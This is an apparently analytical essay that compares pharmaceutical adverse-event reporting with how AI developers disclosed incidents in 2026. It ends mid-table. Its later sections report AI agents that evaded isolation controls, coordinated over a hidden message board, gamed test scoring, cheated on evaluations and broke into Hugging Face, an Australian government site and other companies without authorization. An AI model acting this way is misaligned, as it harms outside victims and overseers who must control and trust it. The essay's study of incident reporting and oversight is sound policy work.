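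The FDA can stop a trial, or keep it from starting, with an order called a clinical hold, which it can issue by telephone. The eCFR lists the grounds, which include an "unreasonable and significant risk" to patients and a brochure that is misleading or materially incomplete. Neither requires the FDA to prove that the drug injured any particular patient. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. The sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold, but the trial stays stopped until the FDA allows it to proceed, so a long dispute prolongs the delay.

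Two other provisions favor honest reporting. A report is not an admission that the drug did the harm, and the company may go on denying it. The FDA can also end a trial program, or withdraw an approved drug, because the company failed to report. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, that makes the penalty for silence, F, about as large as the cost of a halt, H. Reporting then pays whenever

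p > q/(1 + q)

where p is the chance that a hidden event comes out and q the chance that a known event leads to a halt. If one report in 50 led to a hold, reporting would pay once the chance of discovery passed about 2 percent. This assumes that the FDA would actually use its power to withdraw a drug over missing reports.

Sponsors often seem to send the FDA too many safety reports. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, audited 160 expedited reports from cancer drug trials and found only 22 informative. A sponsor that is unsure whether its drug caused the harm risks little by reporting it, since one more report among thousands seldom stops a trial.

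### Gene therapy, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs largely controlled it. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was not expected to benefit participants. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a disabled virus carrying a working gene into the artery that supplies the liver. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction to the virus.

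Patterson (2000) told the Senate in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* that the researchers had immediately reported Gelsinger's death to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and had attributed it to the gene transfer. According to Seachrist, the FDA had heard about the reaction while Gelsinger was still alive.

The researchers had been slower with earlier warnings. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* reports that several previous participants had shown signs of liver damage severe enough that the trial's protocol required a pause. The researchers did not pause the trial or immediately tell the FDA. They also did not promptly pass on results showing that monkeys given about 15 times Gelsinger's dose had developed liver failure, which killed some of them. The halt rule had a fairly precise trigger, but the researchers themselves had to apply it. James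 Wilson, the trial's sponsor and the head of the university's gene therapy institute, held a 30 percent stake with family members in a company that supplied more than $4 million a year of the institute's budget. Wilson said money had played no part in any clinical decision.

In January 2000 the FDA shut down all of the institute's trials. Five years later the university paid $517,496 to settle federal claims, without accepting the allegations.

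After the death, the NIH asked other researchers who used the same type of virus for their safety data. Under its rule, which was broader than the FDA's, researchers at institutions with NIH funding for this kind of work had to report every serious adverse event immediately, whether or not the treatment had caused it. The replies brought the total to 691 serious adverse events, 652 of them new to the NIH, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. Researchers had promptly reported only 39, or just under 6 percent, as the Science History Institute's magazine, Distillations, also notes. The NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

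The researchers had not hidden the events from the FDA, which could stop their trials, despite the appearance of large-scale concealment. In *Statement by William F. Raub, Ph.D*, Raub (2000) told the Senate that the FDA and the NIH had checked together and found that the adverse events had reached the FDA properly and on time. The NIH could not order a clinical hold, although it could cut off an institution's funding. It made its reports public, whereas the FDA had to keep most of what it received confidential.

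Fear of a halt explains very little of gene therapy researchers' failure to report to the NIH. Some researchers said they thought the reporting requirement had ended in 1996, when the agency lost its authority to approve gene therapy experiments. California Healthline reports that LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told senators that researchers stopped taking the NIH's gene therapy committee seriously after that. Others admitted that news of deaths, even those unrelated to the treatment, could "shake investor confidence". California Healthline also reports that Schering-Plough, a drug company, asked the NIH to keep some patient data confidential. A spokesperson said the agency "would still get everything" and that the request concerned only public access.

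Six patients died in trials in which the researchers Ronald Crystal and Jeffrey Isner were trying to grow new blood vessels around blocked ones. According to CBS News' *6 Deaths In Gene Therapy Study*, both men believed the patients' existing illnesses had killed them, and both said they had told the FDA about the deaths. Crystal did not think the law also required a report to the NIH, while Isner was unsure and called the omission an oversight.

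They may well have been right about the deaths. Patterson, who ran the NIH office that received the reports, said most of the reported events came from the patients' diseases, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known side effects such as fever. But a researcher who sees one death cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. Without news of other trials, "you can't put two and two together", Patterson said, as quoted by California Healthline. At another medical center, three of the first six patients in a gene therapy trial had died by June 1999, when the trial was suspended. All the participants had terminal cancer, so the therapy may not have caused the deaths, but the NIH did not learn of them until after Gelsinger died.

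### Sarepta, 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. Two patients died of acute liver failure after taking it. Sarepta disclosed the first death in March 2025 and the second in June. Both patients could no longer walk, and in June the company stopped supplying Elevidys to others who couldn't walk. A third patient, an adult, died in an early trial of SRP-9004, a Sarepta gene therapy for a different muscle disease.

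Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) says the company told the FDA on 20 June that a third patient's condition was life-threatening, and on 3 July that the patient had died. It also told doctors and the leaders of patient groups. In mid-July Sarepta published a corporate update announcing a restructuring and a stronger warning on Elevidys, and its shares rose about 18 percent. The update did not mention the third death, which became public that Friday, 18 July, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*.

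The same day, the FDA placed a clinical hold on Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease in the third case. A clinical hold covers only trials, and Elevidys was already on sale, so the agency asked the company to stop all shipments voluntarily. Sarepta refused, which WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called "highly unusual". The company had recently laid off 500 employees, and Elevidys was its leading product.

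Sarepta argued that SRP-9004 was a different product, given at a different dose and made by a different process. It also said that its data showed "no new or changed safety signals" among Duchenne patients who could still walk (Myshko, 2025). The FDA was concerned because three people had died of liver failure after treatments that used the same modified virus to deliver a gene. Both descriptions were accurate, but the two sides disagreed over whether the product was a single therapy or the viral technology that several therapies shared. An AI developer that runs a chatbot, a coding agent and a customer-service tool on one model could make Sarepta's argument after an incident with any of them.

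None of the three patients who died was a Duchenne patient who could walk, but that is weaker evidence of safety for such patients than it sounds. If none of n patients has died, the risk of death could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 600 patients, for example, the risk could be as high as about one in 200.

Sarepta soon gave way and had halted all shipments by 22 July, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). An eight-year-old boy in Brazil had also died after taking Elevidys, but the FDA and the Brazilian authorities concluded that the therapy had not caused his death. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that by 30 July Sarepta had followed the FDA's recommendation and resumed shipments for patients who could walk, but not for those who couldn't.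 That November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning, about liver failure. Sales were still declining when Sarepta appointed a new chief executive the following July, according to Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026).

Sarepta was at least partly right about the patients who could walk, since the FDA let them have the drug again within about a week. But the FDA acted 15 days after it learned of the third death, on the day the public found out. It may have needed those days to investigate, as the California DMV may have needed 11 days with the full Cruise video. Another company could just as easily conclude that publicity caused the halt, and that it should keep the next death out of the news.

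### Vioxx: one difference, two explanations

Sarepta and the FDA disagreed for a few days, but the argument over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, lasted more than four years. Merck designed Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To test this, its VIGOR trial gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks.

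Bombardier and colleagues (2000), who published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported heart attacks in 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group and 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. They described the risk as lower with naproxen, about a fifth of that with Vioxx. They could just as accurately have written that patients on Vioxx had four or five times as many heart attacks.

Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split at least that bad for Vioxx would occur by chance about once in 1,300 trials. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks. Aspirin generally prevents fewer than half, so naproxen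 might explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The published paper counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in an *Expression of Concern* that at least two authors had known about the other three more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the three had occurred after a cutoff date set in advance. The editors objected that this cutoff was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, a difference that favored Vioxx. Because the three patients had not been at high risk of heart disease, leaving them out made it easier to suggest that the danger was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin anyway. Merck had given the FDA the full count in October 2000, before the paper appeared, and the count became public the following February.

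A trial testing whether Vioxx prevents growths in the colon settled the matter. It compared the drug with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo, a rate 1.92 times as high. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. The company had sold about $2.5 billion of the drug in 2003.

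About 27,000 lawsuits followed, and each plaintiff had to show that Vioxx had caused a particular person's heart attack or stroke. Merck could usually point to age, smoking or blood pressure as another possible cause. In the first trial, in 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of Robert Ernst, who had died of an irregular heartbeat. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2008 for lack of evidence that a blood clot had caused his death. Merck won most of the cases that went to a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to settle most of the lawsuits for $4.85 billion.

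The plaintiffs' difficulty is partly arithmetic. If a drug multiplies the rate of an event by R, then on simple assumptions the share of events among its users that it caused is

(R − 1)/R

With R at 1.92, that is 48 percent. A civil court requires a probability above 50 percent that the drug caused the harm, so the typical patient in the placebo trial would always lose, even though the drug was responsible for nearly half of all the events. If the FDA had judged Vioxx one patient at a time, it could have kept finding no proof of harm for as long as Merck sold the drug.

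### Why doctors leave reactions unreported

Regulators never hear about most harm from drugs on sale, and companies are not the main reason. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions doctors and hospitals reported with the number that probably occurred. In the median study, 94 percent went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

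More recent figures come from hospitals' internal systems and cover all harm to patients, not only harm from drugs. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospitals had recorded about 14 percent of the harm to their Medicare patients. In 2025 the same office found that they had recorded about half. The two audits used methods too different for the increase to prove that recording had improved.

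Doctors have no product to protect and would lose nothing from a halt, but they too leave drug reactions unreported. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals do not report. Nearly all of the studies mentioned a belief that only severe reactions need reporting. About three quarters mentioned lack of time or interest, and a similar share mentioned embarrassment about reporting a mere suspicion. Staff in the 2012 hospital audit had also usually not thought of the unreported events as something to report.

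Companies that use AI systems will probably behave in much the same way. If an AI agent corrupts a spreadsheet, the business will restore the backup and may never work out whether the agent or an employee was at fault. A low number of customer reports would therefore be poor evidence either that anyone is hiding incidents or that a model is safe. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favor a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI, as Dixon and Frase do, but would at first require developers to report only a short list of severe events.

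### Acting before anyone agrees on the cause

The simplest way to keep a dispute over causation from delaying a report is to require reports regardless of cause, as the NIH did for gene therapy and the FDA does for most events after a drug is approved. The sponsor can still argue that the drug did not cause the event, but only after the regulator knows about it.

The drawback is the number of reports. In March 2000 a working group of the NIH's gene therapy committee proposed that an independent monitor, rather than the researcher, should judge whether an event might be related to the treatment, and that researchers should then immediately report every possibly related event that was serious or unexpected. M. Louise Markert, a member from Duke University, objected that very sick patients have "innumerable adverse events" and that reporting them all would be a great burden. Another member,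 C. Estuardo Aguilar-Cordova, said that "data isn't equivalent to information" and that only the FDA had the staff to turn data into information. But NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) reports that some members of a later panel thought it a mistake to limit fast reports to events that were serious, related and unexpected when the field was so new. In a new field nobody knows what to expect or which events are related, and AI is at least as new now as gene therapy was then.

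Large trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee of outside doctors and statisticians. Its members can see which patients are getting the drug while the trial is running, which the patients and their doctors usually cannot. Before the trial starts, the board normally agrees on a stopping rule, which sets how large a difference between the groups would justify ending the trial early. The rule has to allow for repeated checks of the data. If a board checked a harmless drug five times, using the usual 5 percent test at each check, it would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping rules therefore often require very strong evidence at the first check and move towards the usual standard by the last, although many boards accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm.

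A monitoring board may not stop a trial even when it sees signs of harm. VIGOR's board noticed more heart trouble in the Vioxx group in late 1999 but let the trial finish. Boards also meet only a few times a year, as the NIH panel pointed out, so they cannot respond to an emergency.

Vaccine regulators look for harm by continuously comparing rates of illness. They use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that uses health records, so a case counts even if no doctor reported it. Suppose two cases of some illness would normally occur among the people vaccinated so far, and the records show eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in 900 such comparisons. The regulator can pause the vaccine on that basis without knowing which of the eight people it harmed, and perhaps two would have fallen ill anyway. As with trials, the threshold has to be strict enough to allow for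 repeated checking. Gailmard and colleagues cite this kind of analysis as a reason for AI regulators to evaluate reports continuously.

### Which of these methods suit AI incidents

Reporting regardless of cause would be the easiest practice to apply to AI. A law could require a report whenever an AI agent enters a system without permission, whether the fault lay with the model, the user or a badly configured test. Lawmakers would have to keep the list of reportable events short to limit the volume, because AI agents make small mistakes far more often than patients have seizures.

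Comparing rates would work well for fairly common harms in widely used products. Suppose the current version of a coding agent wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 sessions, and a new version does so twice. After two million sessions with each, the developer would expect about 20 deletions from the old version and 40 from the new, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A popular service could reach two million sessions within days, while a drug trial needs years. Developers can also give a new version to a random share of users first, which creates a proper control group. Comparing rates could also help with harms that have many causes, such as a user's mental health crisis, where a single case can seldom show what the chatbot contributed. But only the developer knows how many sessions there were, so a regulator would need that figure as well as the incident reports.

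The most serious incidents are usually too rare for a comparison of rates. Some can be attributed to the AI without one, just as a single case of liver injury can be enough to implicate a drug in a trial, because the harm would be very unlikely otherwise. If a break-in to another company's network came from a test environment where an agent was working, there is little doubt that the agent was involved. The developer may still dispute what the agent's instructions were or who left the connection open.

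Those arguments are easier to test with software than with patients. Nobody can rerun Robert Ernst's last months without Vioxx. An engineer with complete logs and the same version of the model can often rebuild the situation, run it a thousand times, then change one thing and repeat the runs. If the agent breaks out in 30 runs with the employee's configuration mistake and in 28 without it, the mistake was not the main cause. But a rebuilt environment never quite matches the original, especially if the agent was dealing with outside systems, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The developer also holds the logs and the model, so unless outsiders can repeat the runs, it would again be judging its own product.

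A monitoring board for a large training run would need more adapting. Its members would need direct access to incident logs and would have to meet weekly or whenever called, since a run could end before a quarterly meeting. They would also have to write stopping rules for behavior that nobody has seen yet. The researchers in Gelsinger's trial did not apply their own stopping rules, so even a crude rule might help if someone other than the developer applied it.

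## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Like the researchers in Gelsinger's trial, OpenAI's staff had to judge for themselves whether to stop a test that was going wrong. On 27 June 2026, an alert led them to AI agents that were using one of OpenAI's servers to leave each other messages and move through the company's network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

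Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic caused incidents in 2026 that affected outsiders. None of the three companies faced an automatic halt, so these cases only show how developers disclose incidents when a report brings embarrassment, and perhaps legal trouble, but does not guarantee a shutdown. A halt was still possible, since the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline that June.

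### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off. The agents got around controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, then worked together to break into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The 16 July entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

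| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew | What was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 27 June | An alert exposed the message board again, and the run continued | OpenAI's responders | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident over a compromised server | Its security leaders, who did not know about the message board | Nothing |
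| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Hugging Face and law enforcement, but not whose model it was | An attack by unidentified AI agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | Both companies | No change |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone | OpenAI's models did it |
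| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports | Everyone | The scale of the attack and the earlier warnings |

OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before 11 July. In late May, the team that saw the message board also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, responders traced unusual network traffic to an ExploitGym run. On 5 July, responders looking into a crashed server found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

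According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. They treated the event as an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

The 27 June alert is the most awkward of the three warnings for OpenAI, because staff considered stopping the run and decided against it. It is also the easiest to miss, because the technical report describes it in the text but leaves it out of the table of key events at the end. The timeline in OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also omits it, going from 26 June to 4 July. The post does mention the late May sighting, and OpenAI is franker there about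 the warnings in general. OpenAI wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have".

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this. An alert on 19 July concerned continuing intrusions by agents on OpenAI's internal network. The next day, responders investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were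 investigating the same event.

OpenAI did not detect the agents before they breached Hugging Face, partly because it was not using its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm avoids tests because it fears having to publish the results. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had such a motive, but a company that did could have made the same choice and given the same explanation.

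### The first account and the later ones

OpenAI (2026) called its 21 July post preliminary and promised more information after the investigation. Much changed over the next five weeks.

| | 21 July | By 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Other outside services | None mentioned | Accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests |
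| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
| The agents' aim | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| The main model | "Pre-release" | An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |

OpenAI probably did not know some of this on 21 July. The number of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work with Redwood Research, another research group. Its investigators had to rely on AI for much of the reading. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of finding one another, days before attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were after the solutions, was a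 reasonable guess a day into the investigation.

But OpenAI did know other things on 21 July that it left out.

The most important omission from OpenAI's 21 July post was the security incident of 5 July. OpenAI's security leaders had handled that incident, so they knew that the same server had already been compromised and that they had tried to fix it. The post describes the test environment as "highly isolated" and attributes the agents' escape to a previously unknown flaw, so a reader would naturally assume this was the first failure. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI should stop its tests would have wanted to know that an earlier repair had failed, because the decision depends on whether the same thing could happen again.

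OpenAI also knew by 20 July that the agents had stored stolen data in an account on another company's service. It first wrote publicly about accounts on other services on 28 July. A week's delay is easy to defend, since an account's owner should hear about a break-in before the public does, and OpenAI was still finding more accounts.

The message board is a less clear case. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for it, but they may not yet have understood what they had found. OpenAI made the message board public on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By 21 July, one team had known about the late May sighting for eight weeks, but the people who wrote the post may not have known about it.

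In its first post, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," which is true but gives the wrong impression. On 19 July, the team discovered the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. To its credit, OpenAI wrote in the next paragraph that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before the two companies spoke.

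OpenAI made a similar statement in its 28 July update, writing that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with this, but adds that on 19 July a different internal model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own servers, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next release, though OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages. The July statement covered what customers were most likely to ask about, but because it was limited to the Hugging Face exploit, it left out the 19 July event, which might have worried them. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the wording to exclude that event, and it may not yet have known which model was involved.

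By then OpenAI was under pressure to publish more. Helen Toner, who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Late in July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full report came a month later and still left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Forlini asked about the omission and got no reply.

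The 21 July post was a quick but incomplete report, and it is hard to call it concealment. OpenAI admitted the central and most damaging fact, that its models had broken into another company, whereas Cruise kept the central fact of its crash from the press. Omitting the 5 July incident was still a fault. The omission took five weeks to correct, and a regulator relying on the first account would have underestimated the risk during that time.

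### What OpenAI stopped, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later, on 21 July. No regulator had ordered it to publish, though the law may have required some reporting.

OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that it cared about anything besides money. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face said that its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Law enforcement was already involved. The chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, called p in the earlier model, was therefore close to 1. A company that cared only about money would also have disclosed the incident quickly, to get credit for doing so.

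OpenAI's restrictions on its own models cost it more. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it, but it missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

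So a frontier developer did halt important work after an incident, without an order. Its earlier decisions were quite different:

- On 27 June, it let the run continue.
- On 5 July, it took the server offline, and it resumed testing two days later.
- On 19 July, it began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day it had blocked the test entirely.

Until mid-July, only OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. One explanation for the change is that the company stopped its models once the public was watching, and another is that it did so once they had hurt somebody, as most people would expect. These explanations are hard to separate because an attack on another company is both more serious than a compromised internal server and much harder to keep quiet. OpenAI stopped the runs on 19 July, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face, which slightly favors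 the second explanation. But by then the agents had taken over a large part of one of its research clusters, so it had little choice.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to a halt rule of its own. If one of its monitors raises a very serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

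The rule's weakness is that the people who decide whether an alert is false work for the company whose run would stop, and some of them may have spent months on that run. A pause of only a few hours probably gives them little reason to cheat. If every confirmed alert also went to a regulator who could order a long halt, they would be under much more pressure to dismiss alerts in the same 30 minutes.

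An external halt rule might also have changed what happened in late May. If the law had required a halt whenever an agent in training reached the internet without permission, the team that saw this happen would have had a motive to stay silent, because writing it up could have stopped a major training run. Even without such a rule, the information didn't reach the leaders who needed it. Like the doctors who don't report drug reactions, people at OpenAI seem to have missed the significance of what they saw or assumed that it was someone else's problem.

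### Australia: 84 days or one month

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other cases. It found one from 18 June, when an agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Nobody had asked it to break in. The site held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

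Accounts of how long OpenAI took to tell the Australian government range from a month to nearly three months. They can be reconciled using Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June, the break-in | 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 55 |
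| 12 August | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the government | 29 |
| 18 June | 10 September | 84 |

Both figures are correct, but they measure different failures. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI was unaware of what its agent had done for the first 55 days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the victim. It may have known for longer, since the records show only that it had documented the incident by 12 August. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, so counting in local time gives a total of 83 days. It is therefore unfair to say that OpenAI waited nearly three months, though it was also responsible for not noticing sooner.

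OpenAI also gave notice in an odd way. It emailed an address for public tips about security problems and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of the server's internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But an outside researcher who had found a weakness in the site would have sent much the same message to the same address. OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had broken into a government system, and it could have telephoned a minister.

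Government staff added to the delay by opening the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and taking until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach that week, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and that an inquiry would consider whether it could face criminal charges, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

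OpenAI apologized a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it should have responded better. It acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). The activity involved websites and systems linked to four public bodies, two of them run by state governments (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

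On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized again in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company now understood that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support laws that make reporting mandatory.

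Hashim (2026) argues in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* that OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in matters more than the break-in itself. That seems right. The data was not very sensitive, and the government has since published it. But OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia, whereas it told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. The delay came even though, by August, OpenAI had just been through the most public AI incident of the year. It published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks after its security team recorded the Medicare break-in and two weeks before it wrote to the government.

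The earlier model would predict this difference, since Hugging Face had the evidence to identify OpenAI, while Australia's security agencies had not noticed anything. The difference also has innocent explanations. Hugging Face had an emergency, with live credentials in the wrong hands, while the Medicare break-in had been over for weeks. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing what it described as "billions" of agent runs, and checking the results of such a search takes time.

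OpenAI told Australia about the incident late and badly, but the model would not predict that it told Australia at all. If the government was unlikely to find out, a company that cared only about money would have kept quiet and avoided the apologies, the parliamentary hearing and the talk of criminal charges. Perhaps OpenAI thought the truth would come out anyway, with so many journalists now looking into its agents. Or perhaps the people doing the review thought the government ought to know.

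Another developer would see that OpenAI suffered for reporting. Albanese complained about how late the report came and how OpenAI made it, which should encourage developers to report promptly. But most of the headlines were about the break-in itself and would have appeared even if OpenAI had called the government on 12 August.

### Gemini and the visa applications

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Such a promise is easy to make about a hypothetical incident, but two other cases from 2026 give some idea of how Google and Anthropic behave in practice.

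Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. The public found out nearly two months later, after a press inquiry. The delay resembles OpenAI's in Australia, but this case also involves a testing lab. When something goes wrong during such a test, the developer and the lab can each assume that the other will report it. Each has a reason to prefer that, because the developer wants to protect its model's reputation and the lab wants to keep testing the developer's models. They can also easily dispute the cause, since the model did the hacking and the lab set up the test. A reporting rule that names only the developer would leave it free to say that someone else was responsible for the incident.

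The two months also measure only how long the public waited. A company can tell the victims at once and the public much later. For the three companies, telling the victims promptly matters more, but a private warning to the victims would not have helped other developers and regulators, who might be running similar tests.

Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the company reported this itself. That is a better record than OpenAI's or Google's, but the incident was also much less serious. Reporting it did Anthropic little harm and may even have helped its reputation for openness. Under the earlier model, a company should readily report an incident when the cost of a halt (H) and the chance of one (q) are both negligible. The visa applications therefore don't show how Anthropic would report a break-in at another company.

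The four incidents are also only the ones that became public, two of them through someone outside the developer. The list would not include an incident that a developer successfully hid or never detected, and OpenAI nearly failed to detect the Medicare case.

### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

OpenAI had another disclosure problem in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behavior during training and testing.

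That was a fair point. Companies have established procedures for leaks of customer data, but there was no settled view of what to do when an agent leaves notes for other agents on a stranger's website. The incident did little damage, and there must be many like it. But it was also an early sign of the behavior that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good reason for others to hear about it.

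Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines for disclosing new ones. Its new framework covers what the company calls misalignment, including cases where models act without authorization, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. The White House demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately.

Voluntary deadlines are useful because they turn a vague promise into one that outsiders can check. If OpenAI misses a deadline it has published, journalists and customers can say so. But they need to know when the period began, and in the 2026 incidents the length of the delay depends heavily on which starting point is used. The following intervals all end on the day OpenAI told the victim.

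| Clock starts when | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
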